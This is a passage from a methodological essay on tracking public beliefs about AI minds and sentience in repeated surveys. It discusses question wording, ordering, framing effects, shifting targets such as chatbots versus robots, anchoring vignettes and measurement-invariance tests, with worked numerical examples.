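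Leaving out people who answer "not sure" can also create a false trend. Suppose that in the next wave 14% of the public moves from "not sure" to "no" and nobody else changes their answer. The shares are now 18.8% yes, 56.2% no and 25.0% not sure. Among people with a definite view, the share answering "yes" falls from 31% to 25%, even though the same people still answer "yes". Publishing all three shares in every wave avoids this problem.

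On the AIMS statements about moral and social attitudes, respondents could choose "no opinion" instead of agreeing or disagreeing. In 2021, an average of 17% to 18% chose it for statements about protecting AI or its rights, compared with 4% to 5% for statements about animals and the environment. Pauketat and colleagues excluded these answers from the percentage who agreed, but counted them as the midpoint (4 on a scale from 1 to 7) when calculating indices. As more people form a view, the percentage or the index can change without the other changing.

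The mind sliders have the opposite problem. If a slider has no "not sure" option, people with no idea whether AI is rational still have to mark a number. If they mark 50, their answer looks the same as that of someone who has concluded that AI is moderately rational. A "not sure" box beside the slider would separate the two groups, but adding one halfway through a series would change who contributes to the average.

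### What respondents have already read

The AIMS question about whether any current AI is sentient comes late in the questionnaire. Respondents in 2021 first went through 51 items on moral consideration and social relations, including the mind sliders. Sixteen of these items contain the word "sentient" or "sentience", such as the statement that torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably implied that sentient AI was possible. No group of AIMS respondents answered the sentience question first, so the size of any effect of the earlier items is unknown.

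Other surveys use different sequences. Dreksler and colleagues began by asking which mental capacities are necessary for consciousness, sentience and agency, and when AI would first have them. They then defined subjective experience in detail. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness first and then 20 specific mental states, in random order. Respondents may rate a chatbot's consciousness differently if they have just considered whether it can feel guilt or relief.

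Pauketat and colleagues measured how strongly a short text can affect mind ratings of Corion, the fictional assistant, in four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. Each participant read a list of facts about Corion and a short example, then rated Corion from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, one group read that Corion acts independently and sets its own goals. In the example they read, a cool breeze blows in, and Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The other group read that Corion cannot act independently or set its own goals. The first group's average autonomy rating was 75, and the second's was 12. The first group also rated Corion about 30 points higher for sentience and about 28 points higher on a general mind scale, although the description was about independence and goals. The second experiment described Corion as either sentient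 or not. Describing it as sentient raised the general mind ratings by about 45 points and the autonomy ratings by about 37.

This carry-over shrank when participants read about both capacities. In the third experiment, each participant was told whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The autonomy description accounted for about 2% of the variation in sentience ratings, once the effect of the sentience description was set aside. The equivalent figure in the first experiment was about 30%. Participants apparently inferred sentience from autonomy when the text left sentience open, and stopped doing so when the description covered both.

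The fourth experiment left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" but kept the descriptions, and the ratings still differed greatly. Avoiding a loaded word is therefore not enough if the rest of the text conveys the same idea.

These effects are far larger than a definition in an opinion survey is likely to produce. The text stated as fact that Corion could feel, so high ratings partly showed that participants had understood what they read. A definition of sentience includes no such claim about real AI. The carry-over is more relevant to tracking surveys. If an introduction describes AI systems as acting on their own, respondents may also rate them higher on feeling, which the introduction never mentioned.

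A new survey should ask about minds before it asks about AI rights, suffering or danger, and its introduction should not describe abilities that respondents will later rate. In an existing survey, keeping the order constant matters more than which order is used. If the earlier questions raise every wave's average by 5 points, the change between waves is still correct. If researchers then drop some of those questions to save time, the average may fall by up to 5 points even if opinions haven't changed. This is a realistic risk, because Pauketat and colleagues planned from the start to ask some AIMS questions more often than others.

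### How one public could produce 67%, 19% and 5%

Published figures for belief in AI experience differ widely, and so do the questions behind them.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Possible answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences | 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has") | 67% attributed some |
| AIMS 2023, reported by Anthis and colleagues | Whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient | Yes, no, not sure | 18.8% said yes |
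| Dreksler and colleagues, public sample | How likely it is that AI systems have subjective experience now | A probability | Median 5%, mean 16% |

The first two figures are shares of people, while the third is the probability given by a typical person. To see how much of the gap this difference could explain, imagine 100 people with fixed beliefs about whether current AI has experiences. Of these, 33 put the probability at 0%, 22 at 5%, 26 at 10% and 19 at 65%.

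Colombatto and Fleming's method counts everyone who sees any possibility, which is 67 of the 100 people. The median belief is 5%, and the mean is (22 × 5 + 26 × 10 + 19 × 65) / 100, or 16%. Suppose that on the AIMS question, the 19 people who put the probability at 65% say yes. Of the 48 people at 5% or 10%, 39 say they are not sure and 9 say no, as do the 33 at zero. The result is 19% yes, 42% no and 39% not sure, as in AIMS. The standard deviation of the 100 people's probabilities is 24 points, close to the 23.7 in Dreksler and colleagues' data.

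Differences in wording and counting could therefore account for the entire gap between 67% in one survey and 19% in another. This isn't proven, because other distributions would fit as well, and the surveys also differed in their samples, dates, definitions and the AI that people rated. But the two figures don't show that public opinion is inconsistent or that belief has fallen.

Many summaries of the 67% figure leave out the word "some". Live Science opened its article by saying that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", and the University of Waterloo published the result under a heading that said, in effect, that most people say yes. Peters cites the survey as finding that a majority claimed ChatGPT was conscious. Similar reporting would make Dreksler and colleagues' respondents look like believers. Their median was 5%, so at least half of those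 who answered put the chance at 5% or more, and a headline could truthfully report that most people see some possibility of experience in today's AI.

### Changing a question without losing the trend

Sometimes a question has to change because a term is out of date or respondents misunderstand it. The safest way to change it is to ask both versions in the same wave, each to a random half of the respondents. Any difference between the halves beyond sampling error then comes from the wording.

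Suppose the average for "having feelings" was 30 in the last wave. In the new wave, the half of respondents who see the old wording average 36, and the half who see the new wording average 41. The trend is then a rise of 6 points, and the new wording adds another 5. If everyone had seen the new wording, the rise would have looked like 11 points. Later waves can use only the new wording, with 41 as the baseline.

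The test makes the estimate of change less precise. With 1,200 respondents per wave and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the change between two ordinary waves is about 1.2 points. When only half of the respondents in the second wave see the old wording, it rises to 1.5. The difference between the two halves has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the test can easily miss a wording effect of 2 or 3 points. A larger sample in that wave would help. Repeating the test some years later would also be worthwhile, since answers to the two wordings may diverge as people's understanding of AI changes.

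Each test of wording should change only one thing. In the 2023 supplement to AIMS, the Sentience Institute dropped the word "sentient" from some questions, but it also shifted the emphasis from the moral issues of the main survey to risk and safety. If answers differ between the two surveys, either change could be responsible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested wording systematically.

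An AIMS question asked how many years it will take for AI to become sentient. Respondents typed a number, with special codes for "never" and "already happened". In 2021, 0 meant never and −1 meant already happened, but Pauketat and colleagues swapped the two codes in 2023. The median forecast fell from 10 years to 5, although the change was not statistically significant. Without a split test, researchers can't tell whether the swap contributed to the fall.

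Respondents could easily misuse the old codes. Someone who believes that AI is already sentient could naturally answer "0 years from now", which in 2021 counted as "never". The median excluded "never" answers, so it would have left out these believers and made the forecasts look later.

A few such mistakes could produce the whole fall in the median. Suppose 100 people hold the same beliefs in both waves: 10 think AI will never be sentient, 20 think it already is, 26 expect it in five years, 14 in ten years and 30 later than that. If everyone uses the codes correctly, the median of the 90 people who don't say "never" is 5 years. If 10 of the 20 people who think AI is already sentient type 0 in 2021, only 80 forecasts remain and the median becomes 10 years. Nobody knows how many people made this mistake, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. If half of the 2023 sample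 had seen the old codes, the researchers could have estimated how much of the fall came from the change in codes. Separate buttons for "never" and "already happened" would have made the codes unnecessary.

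## Keeping the rated AI comparable as the technology changes

The wording of a survey question can stay the same while the technology it refers to changes. A respondent who reads "robots/AIs" may picture a humanoid robot one year and a chatbot several years later. Naming a system makes the target clear, but names go out of date. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans which AI tools they knew, and its list included both Bard and Gemini. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, partway through the study. A name that stays in use can also mislead. ChatGPT has kept its name while OpenAI has replaced the models behind it several times.

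Anthis and colleagues used general labels in the main waves of AIMS instead of naming systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because the questions have to stay relevant for years. This was sensible, since few people today would have an opinion about GPT-3. However, general labels leave each respondent to decide which AI to rate.

### "Robots/AIs" and "large language models"

In 2023 the Sentience Institute gave two samples the same four slider questions. The 1,169 people in the main wave rated current "robots/AIs", and those in the supplement rated current large language models.

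| Capacity | Robots/AIs | Large language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 | 9.4 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 | 5.8 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 | 4.6 |

If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 30 points, each difference has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. If the researchers had switched labels between two waves, mind attribution would have appeared to drop on all four capacities.

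The broader label may get higher ratings because respondents can think of the most impressive machine they know. Belief in sentience also depends on how broad the question is. Ladak and colleagues cite AIMS results in which 20% of people believed that at least some existing AIs are sentient, but only 10% believed that ChatGPT is.

However, the supplement also differed from the other survey in emphasising risk and safety. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more threatening tended to attribute less mind to language models. If thinking about danger makes people less willing to attribute a mind to AI, this emphasis could have produced part of the gap. Only a split test could isolate the effect of the label.

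### How widely ratings of real systems vary

The choice of target can matter even more when people rate specific systems. Ladak and colleagues had each participant rate 13 entities chosen at random from a set of 26, which ranged from a plate to an adult human. Each entity was shown with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description.

The AI systems' agency ratings ranged from 21.9 out of 100 for the robot dog Jennie to 39.4 for Cicero, which plays Diplomacy. All were rated between a hard drive and a toddler. The chess and Go program AlphaZero, the humanoid robot Sophia and Tesla's self-driving car were also near the top. ChatGPT and two other chatbots were around the middle, while Siri, Alexa and the Roomba vacuum cleaner were lower. Experience ratings were lower and closer together, from 4.9 for Roomba to 16.9 for Jennie. Sophia and the companion chatbot Replika had the next-highest experience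 ratings, and the other systems' ratings were hard to tell apart.

A survey that replaced Jennie with Cicero would therefore record a rise of almost 18 points in agency, about three times the rise from 30 to 36 in the earlier slider example. The AI systems' ratings were still close together compared with those of a rock (4.0) and an adult (93.7).

Describing each system clarifies what people are rating, but the description may also suggest the answer. Participants read that the program AgentGPT can achieve complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks, then rated how far it can "make plans and work towards goals". They were unfamiliar with several of the systems, so they probably relied heavily on the descriptions.

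### What people picture when they read "AI"

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it. Others named robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). A few named search engines or technology in general.

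Pew has no trend for this question because it had not asked it before, but its other results suggest that the mix is changing. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. *'Scary Robots'* reports an earlier survey of the UK public in which 25% thought AI meant robots. That figure isn't comparable with Pew's 8% because the country and the question were different.

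Cheng and colleagues measured change more directly by asking about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They collected 11,790 usable metaphors in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The comparisons included a tool, a friend, a library and a thief. The researchers used language models to score how human-like and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%.

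The public image of AI had clearly changed, but the metaphor a person chooses depends on both which AI they picture and what they think of it. Someone who used to compare ChatGPT to a library and now compares it to a friend has changed their view of one product. Someone else may have made the same switch because they used to picture a search engine and now picture a chatbot, in which case they are rating a different target.

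Such a change in target can create a false trend. Suppose people who picture robots rate AI at 40 on average and people who picture chatbots rate it at 30. If 30% picture chatbots in the first wave and 80% do in the next, the overall averages are:

first wave: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37

next wave: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32

The average falls by 5 points even though nobody has changed their mind about robots or chatbots. This effect equals the change in the share (here 50 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between the groups (here 10 points).

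### Asking respondents what they had in mind

One remedy is to ask respondents in each wave what they pictured, so that analysts can recalculate the average with the first wave's mix. Suppose that in the example both groups also raise their ratings by 3 points, to 43 and 33. The overall average in the next wave is 35, which looks like a fall of 2 from the original 37. With the original 70–30 mix, it would be 40, a rise of 3.

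This correction assumes that people who start picturing a different kind of AI are typical of both the group they leave and the group they join. If they aren't, the correction can produce a false trend. Imagine 100 people, of whom 35 picture robots and give a score of 45, another 35 picture robots and give a score of 35, and 30 picture chatbots and give a score of 30. The people who gave 35 then start picturing chatbots, but no one's score changes. The overall average stays at 37, but the average among people who picture robots rises from 40 to 45, and the average among those who picture chatbots rises from 30 to 32.7. Recalculating with the original mix gives 41.3, a false rise of more than 4 points. It is therefore best to publish the corrected average beside the raw one.

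The question about what people were picturing as "AI" should come after the mind ratings, so that it can't influence them. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* similarly began by asking 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had thought of voice assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic. People may partly reconstruct what they had in mind when asked afterwards, and some probably had no clear picture until the interviewer asked.

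Letting respondents describe the AI they picture in their own words is better than giving them a fixed list, because any list will lack future products. Researchers can keep the original answers and sort them again when new categories appear. Averages for rarely pictured kinds of AI will still be imprecise. If 8% of 1,200 respondents picture robots, their average rating comes from 96 people and has a standard error of about 3 points.

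### Rating several types of AI

Researchers can also choose the mix of AI types themselves by having people rate several in every wave, such as a chatbot, a humanoid robot and a self-driving car. AIMS already does this for moral concern, though not for its mind sliders. Its moral concern questions cover 11 types, including digital copies of human brains, animal-like robots and video game characters. Ladak and colleagues note that brain copies and human-like robots received the most concern and game characters the least.

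An average rating over a fixed list of AI types works like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of the same basket of goods. The average can't change merely because more people think of chatbots when asked about "AI". But researchers must update the list as products appear and disappear, and old and new types should overlap for at least one wave so that the two series can be linked. Giving each respondent a random part of the list keeps the questionnaire short. In the 26-entity study, this still left about 490 ratings per entity, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points if answers have a standard deviation of 30.

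Even if a survey always lists the same types of AI, the systems within each type can improve. To separate technical progress from changing attitudes, researchers could ask people to rate two chatbots, the best one available at the time and one whose description stays the same in every survey. The fixed description could be of a program that answers written questions but keeps no record of earlier conversations. If ratings rise only for the best available chatbot, people are probably responding to new abilities. If they rise equally for both, people have probably become more willing to attribute a mind to chatbots, or are using the scale differently. The comparison becomes less reliable if people start to imagine a modern chatbot when they read the old description.

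### The same AI presented as a companion

People's views of the same type of AI can also change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities.

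People who watched the companion video gave average ratings of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups combined. Each increase is 0.53 points on a scale that spans 6 points, equivalent to about 9 points on a slider from 0 to 100. That is close to the largest gap between the two AIMS labels, even though everyone in this experiment rated "large language models". Ratings of physiological capacities barely differed. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on the mind ratings.

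The companion video described language models as having agency and intentions, so some participants may simply have repeated what they had heard. But the overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again in a new sample of 604 people nine months later. Mind ratings could therefore rise without any technical advance if companies market chatbots more often as companions. Participants gave their ratings in the same session as the video, so the study did not measure how long the effect of one video lasts or how the effects of many conflicting messages combine.

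Human-like wording alone may have less influence. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to opinions about matters such as losing control of AI or its effect on jobs. A text about AI's dangers did change opinions, so the experiment, which had 815 participants in total, could detect a change.

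The two results are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, whereas the companion video contained a different claim about what language models are. Hou and colleagues also did not ask about mental capacities, so their study can't rule out an effect of wording on mind ratings.

### Items that age

The capacities in a survey can go out of date too. Gray and colleagues' 2007 list included communication and memory, both part of the agency dimension. Few machines could hold a conversation then, so saying that a robot could communicate partly attributed a mind to it. Chatbots now communicate, and some recall facts from earlier chats. A respondent who thinks a chatbot has no mind can reasonably rate it 90 for communication.

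In the measurement equation, an item that ages in this way has a higher intercept and a lower loading. Suppose the answer for "communicating" was once 30 + 12 × attitude and is now 85 + 3 × attitude. A person whose attitude is zero now answers 85 instead of 30. Two people whose attitudes are one unit apart now differ by 3 points instead of 12, so the item is much less useful for identifying who attributes more mind to AI. If it is one of four items averaged into an agency score and the other three stay the same, the score of the person at zero rises by 55 / 4, or almost 14 points, with no change in attitude.

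Visible progress doesn't always raise ratings, though. Chen and colleagues asked about five cognitive capacities, including remembering and knowing things, in both November 2024 and August 2025. The average rating fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the average for five emotional capacities barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. Perhaps people who had seen more chatbot errors came to expect more of something before saying that it "knows" things. The samples also differed slightly, because the researchers screened the first by knowledge of AI and the second by use of language models.

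Dropping an ageing item breaks the series, but keeping it without checking it distorts the score. Researchers can keep asking it, report it separately and run a replacement alongside it for a few waves, using a formal test to check whether it has drifted away from the other items. Items such as "having their own motivations" should age more slowly than "remembering", because an impressive performance doesn't settle whether an AI has motivations of its own. Planning may age next, as AI agents increasingly carry out long tasks in steps that users can watch.

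### Rocks, ants, dogs and adults

People may also start to use the slider differently, whichever AI they picture. Researchers can detect this by asking people to rate other entities too, if beliefs about those entities stay the same. A rock and an adult human are good candidates for the ends of the scale, and an ant and a dog for points in between.

Suppose the average agency rating in the first wave is 4 for a rock, 94 for an adult and 40 for AI. AI is then (40 − 4) / (94 − 4) = 40% of the way from rock to adult. In the next wave, the rock still gets 4, but the adult gets 84 and AI gets 36. The raw rating of AI has fallen by 4 points, but its relative position is still (36 − 4) / (84 − 4) = 40%. Respondents seem to have become more reluctant to use high numbers.

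Like Bedeian and colleagues' formula for recalibration, this calculation requires the scale to have stretched or shrunk evenly. Unlike their procedure, it also works in a repeated cross-section such as AIMS, provided that the public's average belief about the comparison entities hasn't changed.

That condition is most likely to hold for the rock and the adult, but these two show little about how people use the middle of the scale, where most ratings of AI fall. The ant and the dog are more informative there, but beliefs about animal minds can change, for instance after news about insect pain. If people came to attribute more feeling to ants, AI would appear to have fallen relative to ants even if views of AI had not changed. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) raise a general objection to fixed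 reference questions picked by experts, asking how the experts know that the questions have stayed comparable. Using several entities allows a partial check, because an adjustment is more believable if the rock, the dog and the adult all support it than if each implies a different one.

Comparison entities can also influence the AI ratings they are meant to correct, since respondents may attribute more of a mind to a chatbot right after rating a rock than right after rating a toddler. An existing survey should therefore add these entities after its AI sliders.

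### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues developed another way to correct for people using a scale differently. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people, who are described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of "Moses", a fictional man who cannot vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's vignette ratings, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

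The simplest version of the method replaces the raw rating of AI with its position among the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions. A rating below the lowest vignette is 1, a rating equal to it is 2, a rating between the lowest and the middle is 3, and so on up to 7. Suppose one respondent rates the vignettes 20, 50 and 80 for thinking analytically and rates current AI 60. Some years later, another respondent rates the vignettes 10, 35 and 70 and rates AI 45. The raw rating of AI is 15 points lower, but both people place AI between the middle and highest vignettes, at position 5.

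The method depends on two assumptions, response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the main question. This may be more likely to hold for ratings of AI than for self-ratings, because respondents judge something other than themselves both times. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of the capacity in a given vignette, apart from random error.

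Equivalence is hard to achieve for machine feelings. If a vignette describes a program that writes sympathetic messages, some people will think it has feelings and others won't. The survey is meant to measure that disagreement, so correcting for it would remove real differences of opinion. A vignette could instead state the mental facts, for example that a fictional robot feels mild discomfort when damaged and feels nothing else. Ratings would then depend mainly on how people use the scale. In the experiments on the fictional assistant Corion, people largely accepted such statements but also inferred other capacities from them.

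Vignettes can also become dated. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, judges the correction by whether it leaves a smaller error than the original one. If people use the scale more strictly, and so rate AI 6 points lower and the vignettes 4 points lower, subtracting the change in the vignette ratings reduces the error from 6 points to 2. But if people use the scale as before and rate the vignettes 4 points lower only because the fictional systems now look primitive, the same subtraction adds a false rise of 4 points to the trend.

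The guide recommends asking the main question first and the vignettes some time later, in mixed order. Researchers can limit the added questions by showing each of four vignettes to a quarter of the sample, so that each respondent answers only one more question per capacity. King and colleagues also have a statistical model that lets researchers include the vignettes in only some waves, but it needs other information, such as age or education, that predicts how people use the scale.

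Even perfect vignettes correct only for differences in how respondents use the answer scale. King and colleagues assume that respondents understand the main question in the same way, so the method cannot detect that "robots/AIs" meant a humanoid to one sample and a chatbot to the next. If a survey has room for only one addition, it should therefore ask what respondents pictured when they answered.

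## Testing whether scores mean the same across waves and cohorts

Comparison entities and vignettes require extra questions, but researchers can also look for problems in the answers they already have. They can check whether each item relates to the attitude behind the scale in the same way across groups, such as survey waves, birth cohorts, or people who use chatbots and people who don't. If it does, the scale has measurement invariance.

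The usual method, multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the measurement equation (answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error) to all groups at once. The analyst first gives each group its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and checks at each step whether the model still describes the answers well. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain which comparisons each step permits in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*.

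### Same factors, same loadings, same intercepts

Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. The model has to fit in each group, and each item needs a reasonable loading. A language-model scale would fail this test if self-awareness belonged with rationality in one wave and with seeking power in the next. Even if the scale passes, scores can't be compared yet, because an item could be strongly related to the attitude in one wave and weakly related in another.

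Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose younger people are one unit above older people in attitude in both waves, but an item's loading falls from 12 to 6. The gap between the age groups on that item shrinks from 12 points to 6, which looks like convergence even though their attitudes are as far apart as before. Equal loadings rule this out, so researchers can compare how strongly the attitude is related to age, chatbot use or other variables in each group.

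Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and comparing averages requires it. When the loadings are equal, the average answer to an item changes between waves as follows:

change in average = change in intercept + loading × change in attitude

If the intercept stays the same, only a change in attitude can move the average. If the intercept changes too, the change in the average combines both effects, as in the earlier rise from 30 to 36.

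Estimating the attitude directly doesn't avoid this problem, because an attitude has no natural zero. If the intercepts are free to differ between waves, the analyst has to set the average attitude to 0 in each wave, even if attitudes changed. Holding the intercepts equal gives both waves the same zero point, so the analyst can set the first wave's average to 0 and estimate how far above or below it the second wave's average is.

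Some researchers also test strict invariance, which requires measurement errors to be the same size in every group. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this test because comparing averages doesn't require it.

### When one item rises by 12 points

Imagine an agency scale with four items: communicating, remembering, planning and self-control. Their intercepts are 50, 45, 40 and 35, and each has a loading of 12. The average attitude is 0 in both waves. In between, chatbots become good at conversation, and a person with the same attitude as before now rates communicating at 62 instead of 50. The scale averages are:

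first wave: (50 + 45 + 40 + 35) / 4 = 42.5

next wave: (62 + 45 + 40 + 35) / 4 = 45.5

The average rises by 3 points. An analyst who trusted the scale would divide 3 by the loading of 12 and conclude that the public's attitude had risen by a quarter of a standard deviation, when it hadn't changed.

The scalar test can detect this. It holds the intercepts equal across waves, so only a change in attitude can explain changes in the item averages. Because the four items have the same loadings, a change in attitude would move them all by the same amount, but they changed by 12, 0, 0 and 0 points. The best fit is a change of 3 points in each, which is 9 points too low for the communicating item and 3 too high for the others. With 1,200 respondents per wave and a standard deviation of 30 points, this mismatch adds about 86 to χ², the measure of total misfit. An increase of 7.8 would be enough for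 statistical significance.

The test finds items that change differently from the rest, so it can miss a problem that affects every item. The table shows how the results change as more of the four intercepts rise by 12 points while the attitude stays the same.

| Items that rise by 12 points | False rise in the scale average | Misfit added to χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 114 |
| 3 | 9 | 86 |
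| 4 | 12 | 0 |

When all four items rise together without a change in attitude, the scale average is wrong by 12 points. The test does not detect the error because the answers are the same as if the attitude had risen by one unit. Recalibration can cause such a shift, so a scale can pass all three steps and still show a false trend. Comparison entities such as a rock or a dog are more useful for detecting this problem.

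### How much misfit is too much

Vandenberg and Lance reviewed these tests for organisational researchers in 2000. Putnick and Bornstein's 2016 literature review, *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that most published tests included the configural, metric and scalar steps. Researchers agree less about how much loss of fit to allow at each step.

The oldest criterion is whether χ² rises significantly. Leitgöb and colleagues report that in simulations this criterion was often too strict and sensitive to sample size. On the example scale, a survey with 1,200 respondents per wave has about an 80% chance of detecting a 4.3-point shift in one item's intercept. A survey with 10,000 per wave has the same chance of detecting a 1.5-point shift, which would move the scale average by less than 0.4 points.

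Most researchers therefore use measures that depend less on sample size, above all the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 means the model's misfit is no greater than expected by chance, and 0 means the model fits no better than the baseline. By convention, a scale passes a step if its CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. Some researchers also require that the RMSEA rise by less than 0.015.

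*Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale*, a study from another field, reports all four steps of such a test. In its comparison of men and women among 560 students, the CFI was 0.973 at the configural step, 0.974 at the metric, 0.975 at the scalar and 0.976 at the strict. The CFI can rise from step to step because each added equality constraint leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

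The 0.01 limit is disputed. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that lacked invariance and found that a limit of 0.002 worked well. Putnick and Bornstein found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance, and lenient criteria could be one reason.

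Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, recommended separate cut-offs for each step, based on two simulation studies. The simulations also showed why any fixed cut-off is hard to interpret. When the faulty items all differed in the same direction, the loss of fit didn't grow steadily with the number of faulty items, much as in the table above. The loss was also smaller when the groups were unequal in size, so a scale passes more easily when one group is much larger than the other.

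The shift needed to reach the 0.01 limit also depends on how strongly a scale's items correlate. In the example, where any two items correlate at only 0.16, the CFI falls by 0.01 when one intercept shifts by about 2.3 points. If the items correlated at 0.7, the same fall would take a shift of about 6 points, enough to move the four-item average by 1.5. Reporting the shift in points as well as the fit is therefore worthwhile.

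The first step can also be too lenient. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers often start from a configural model they have never properly tested. If that model is wrong, the later steps only show that requiring equal loadings and intercepts doesn't make a poor description of the answers any worse.

### What to do when the test fails

The most common remedy, called partial invariance, is to let the faulty items differ between waves and keep the others equal. Putnick and Bornstein found it in about a third of tests. In the example, the analyst would give the communicating item a separate intercept in each wave. The other three items haven't moved, so the estimated change in attitude becomes 0. This corrects only the estimated attitude, so a published trend line of raw scale averages would still show the false rise of 3 points.

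A traditional rule requires at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite some studies that found this insufficient and a more recent simulation in which partial invariance worked well under various conditions. Analysts usually find faulty items by checking which equality constraint, when removed, most improves the model's fit, but this can pick up chance differences. Researchers running a tracking survey can reduce this risk by naming in advance the items most likely to change in meaning, such as communicating and remembering.

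The alignment method automates the search. It starts from the configural model and sets the average attitude in each wave so that as few loadings and intercepts as possible differ between waves. The changes of 12, 0, 0 and 0 points could mean that the attitude stayed the same and one intercept rose, or that the attitude rose by one unit and three intercepts fell. Alignment selects the first explanation because it requires only one faulty item, and here that is correct.

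But if three of the four items had aged, alignment would give the wrong result. It would show the attitude rising by one unit, or 12 points, and identify the only unchanged item as faulty. The raw average would be wrong by 9 points, so alignment would make the error larger. As a rule of thumb, alignment works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. Leitgöb and colleagues add that it can work even when half of them differ, if the true explanation is also the simplest. A sudden advance in AI could easily affect most agency items at once.

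Another approach, Bayesian approximate invariance, lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between groups. It suits comparisons of many groups whose small differences cancel out. It is less suitable for a tracker because changes caused by advancing technology are more likely to go in one direction.

Researchers should show how much their choice of method changes the conclusion. In the example, they could report a rise of 3 points with the full scale and none when the communicating item has its own intercept. If a trend of 10 points becomes 9, readers can probably rely on its direction. If reasonable corrections turn a rise into a fall, researchers would do better to drop the comparison and publish the items separately.

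### When small violations matter

Some researchers think these tests set an unreasonable standard. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that a failed test is inconclusive and has little consequence when researchers compare values across cultures. *The mismeasure of culture* traces the standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, and argues that they are rarely appropriate for comparing groups. A small bias in a hiring test can keep someone from getting a job, but the same bias may hardly affect a national average.

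Researchers disagree about what an average score represents. In the usual model, an underlying attitude causes the ratings, so they should rise and fall together. Welzel and colleagues instead see values as an index built from its parts, which needn't move together, much as a price index combines the prices of bread and petrol. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that Welzel and colleagues do not give enough theoretical support for this view and ignore its disadvantages for validating a scale.

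If the agency score in an AI survey is the average of four ratings, a higher rating for communicating produces a real rise in the score. But it is misleading to present that rise as evidence that people are more ready to see a mind in AI, which is how many readers would understand the trend.

*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* defends the tests with five experiments. In one, participants answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense concept. A useful test should show that the two questionnaires do not measure the same thing.

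Small violations of measurement invariance matter little when the error they cause is small compared with the trend, such as a 1-point error when the average has risen by 15. If the loadings are equal, the error in a scale average is the sum of the intercept shifts divided by the number of items. One item that shifts by 12 points moves a 20-item average by 0.6, a four-item average by 3 and a two-item average by 6. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as +6, −5, +2 and −3 do.

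These conditions are less likely to hold for AI surveys, because their scales are short and their items may all drift in the same direction over time. Errors also accumulate. If a four-item average rises by a spurious 1 point in each wave, it will be 5 points too high after five more waves, even if every comparison of neighbouring waves looked acceptable.

### One, two or four items

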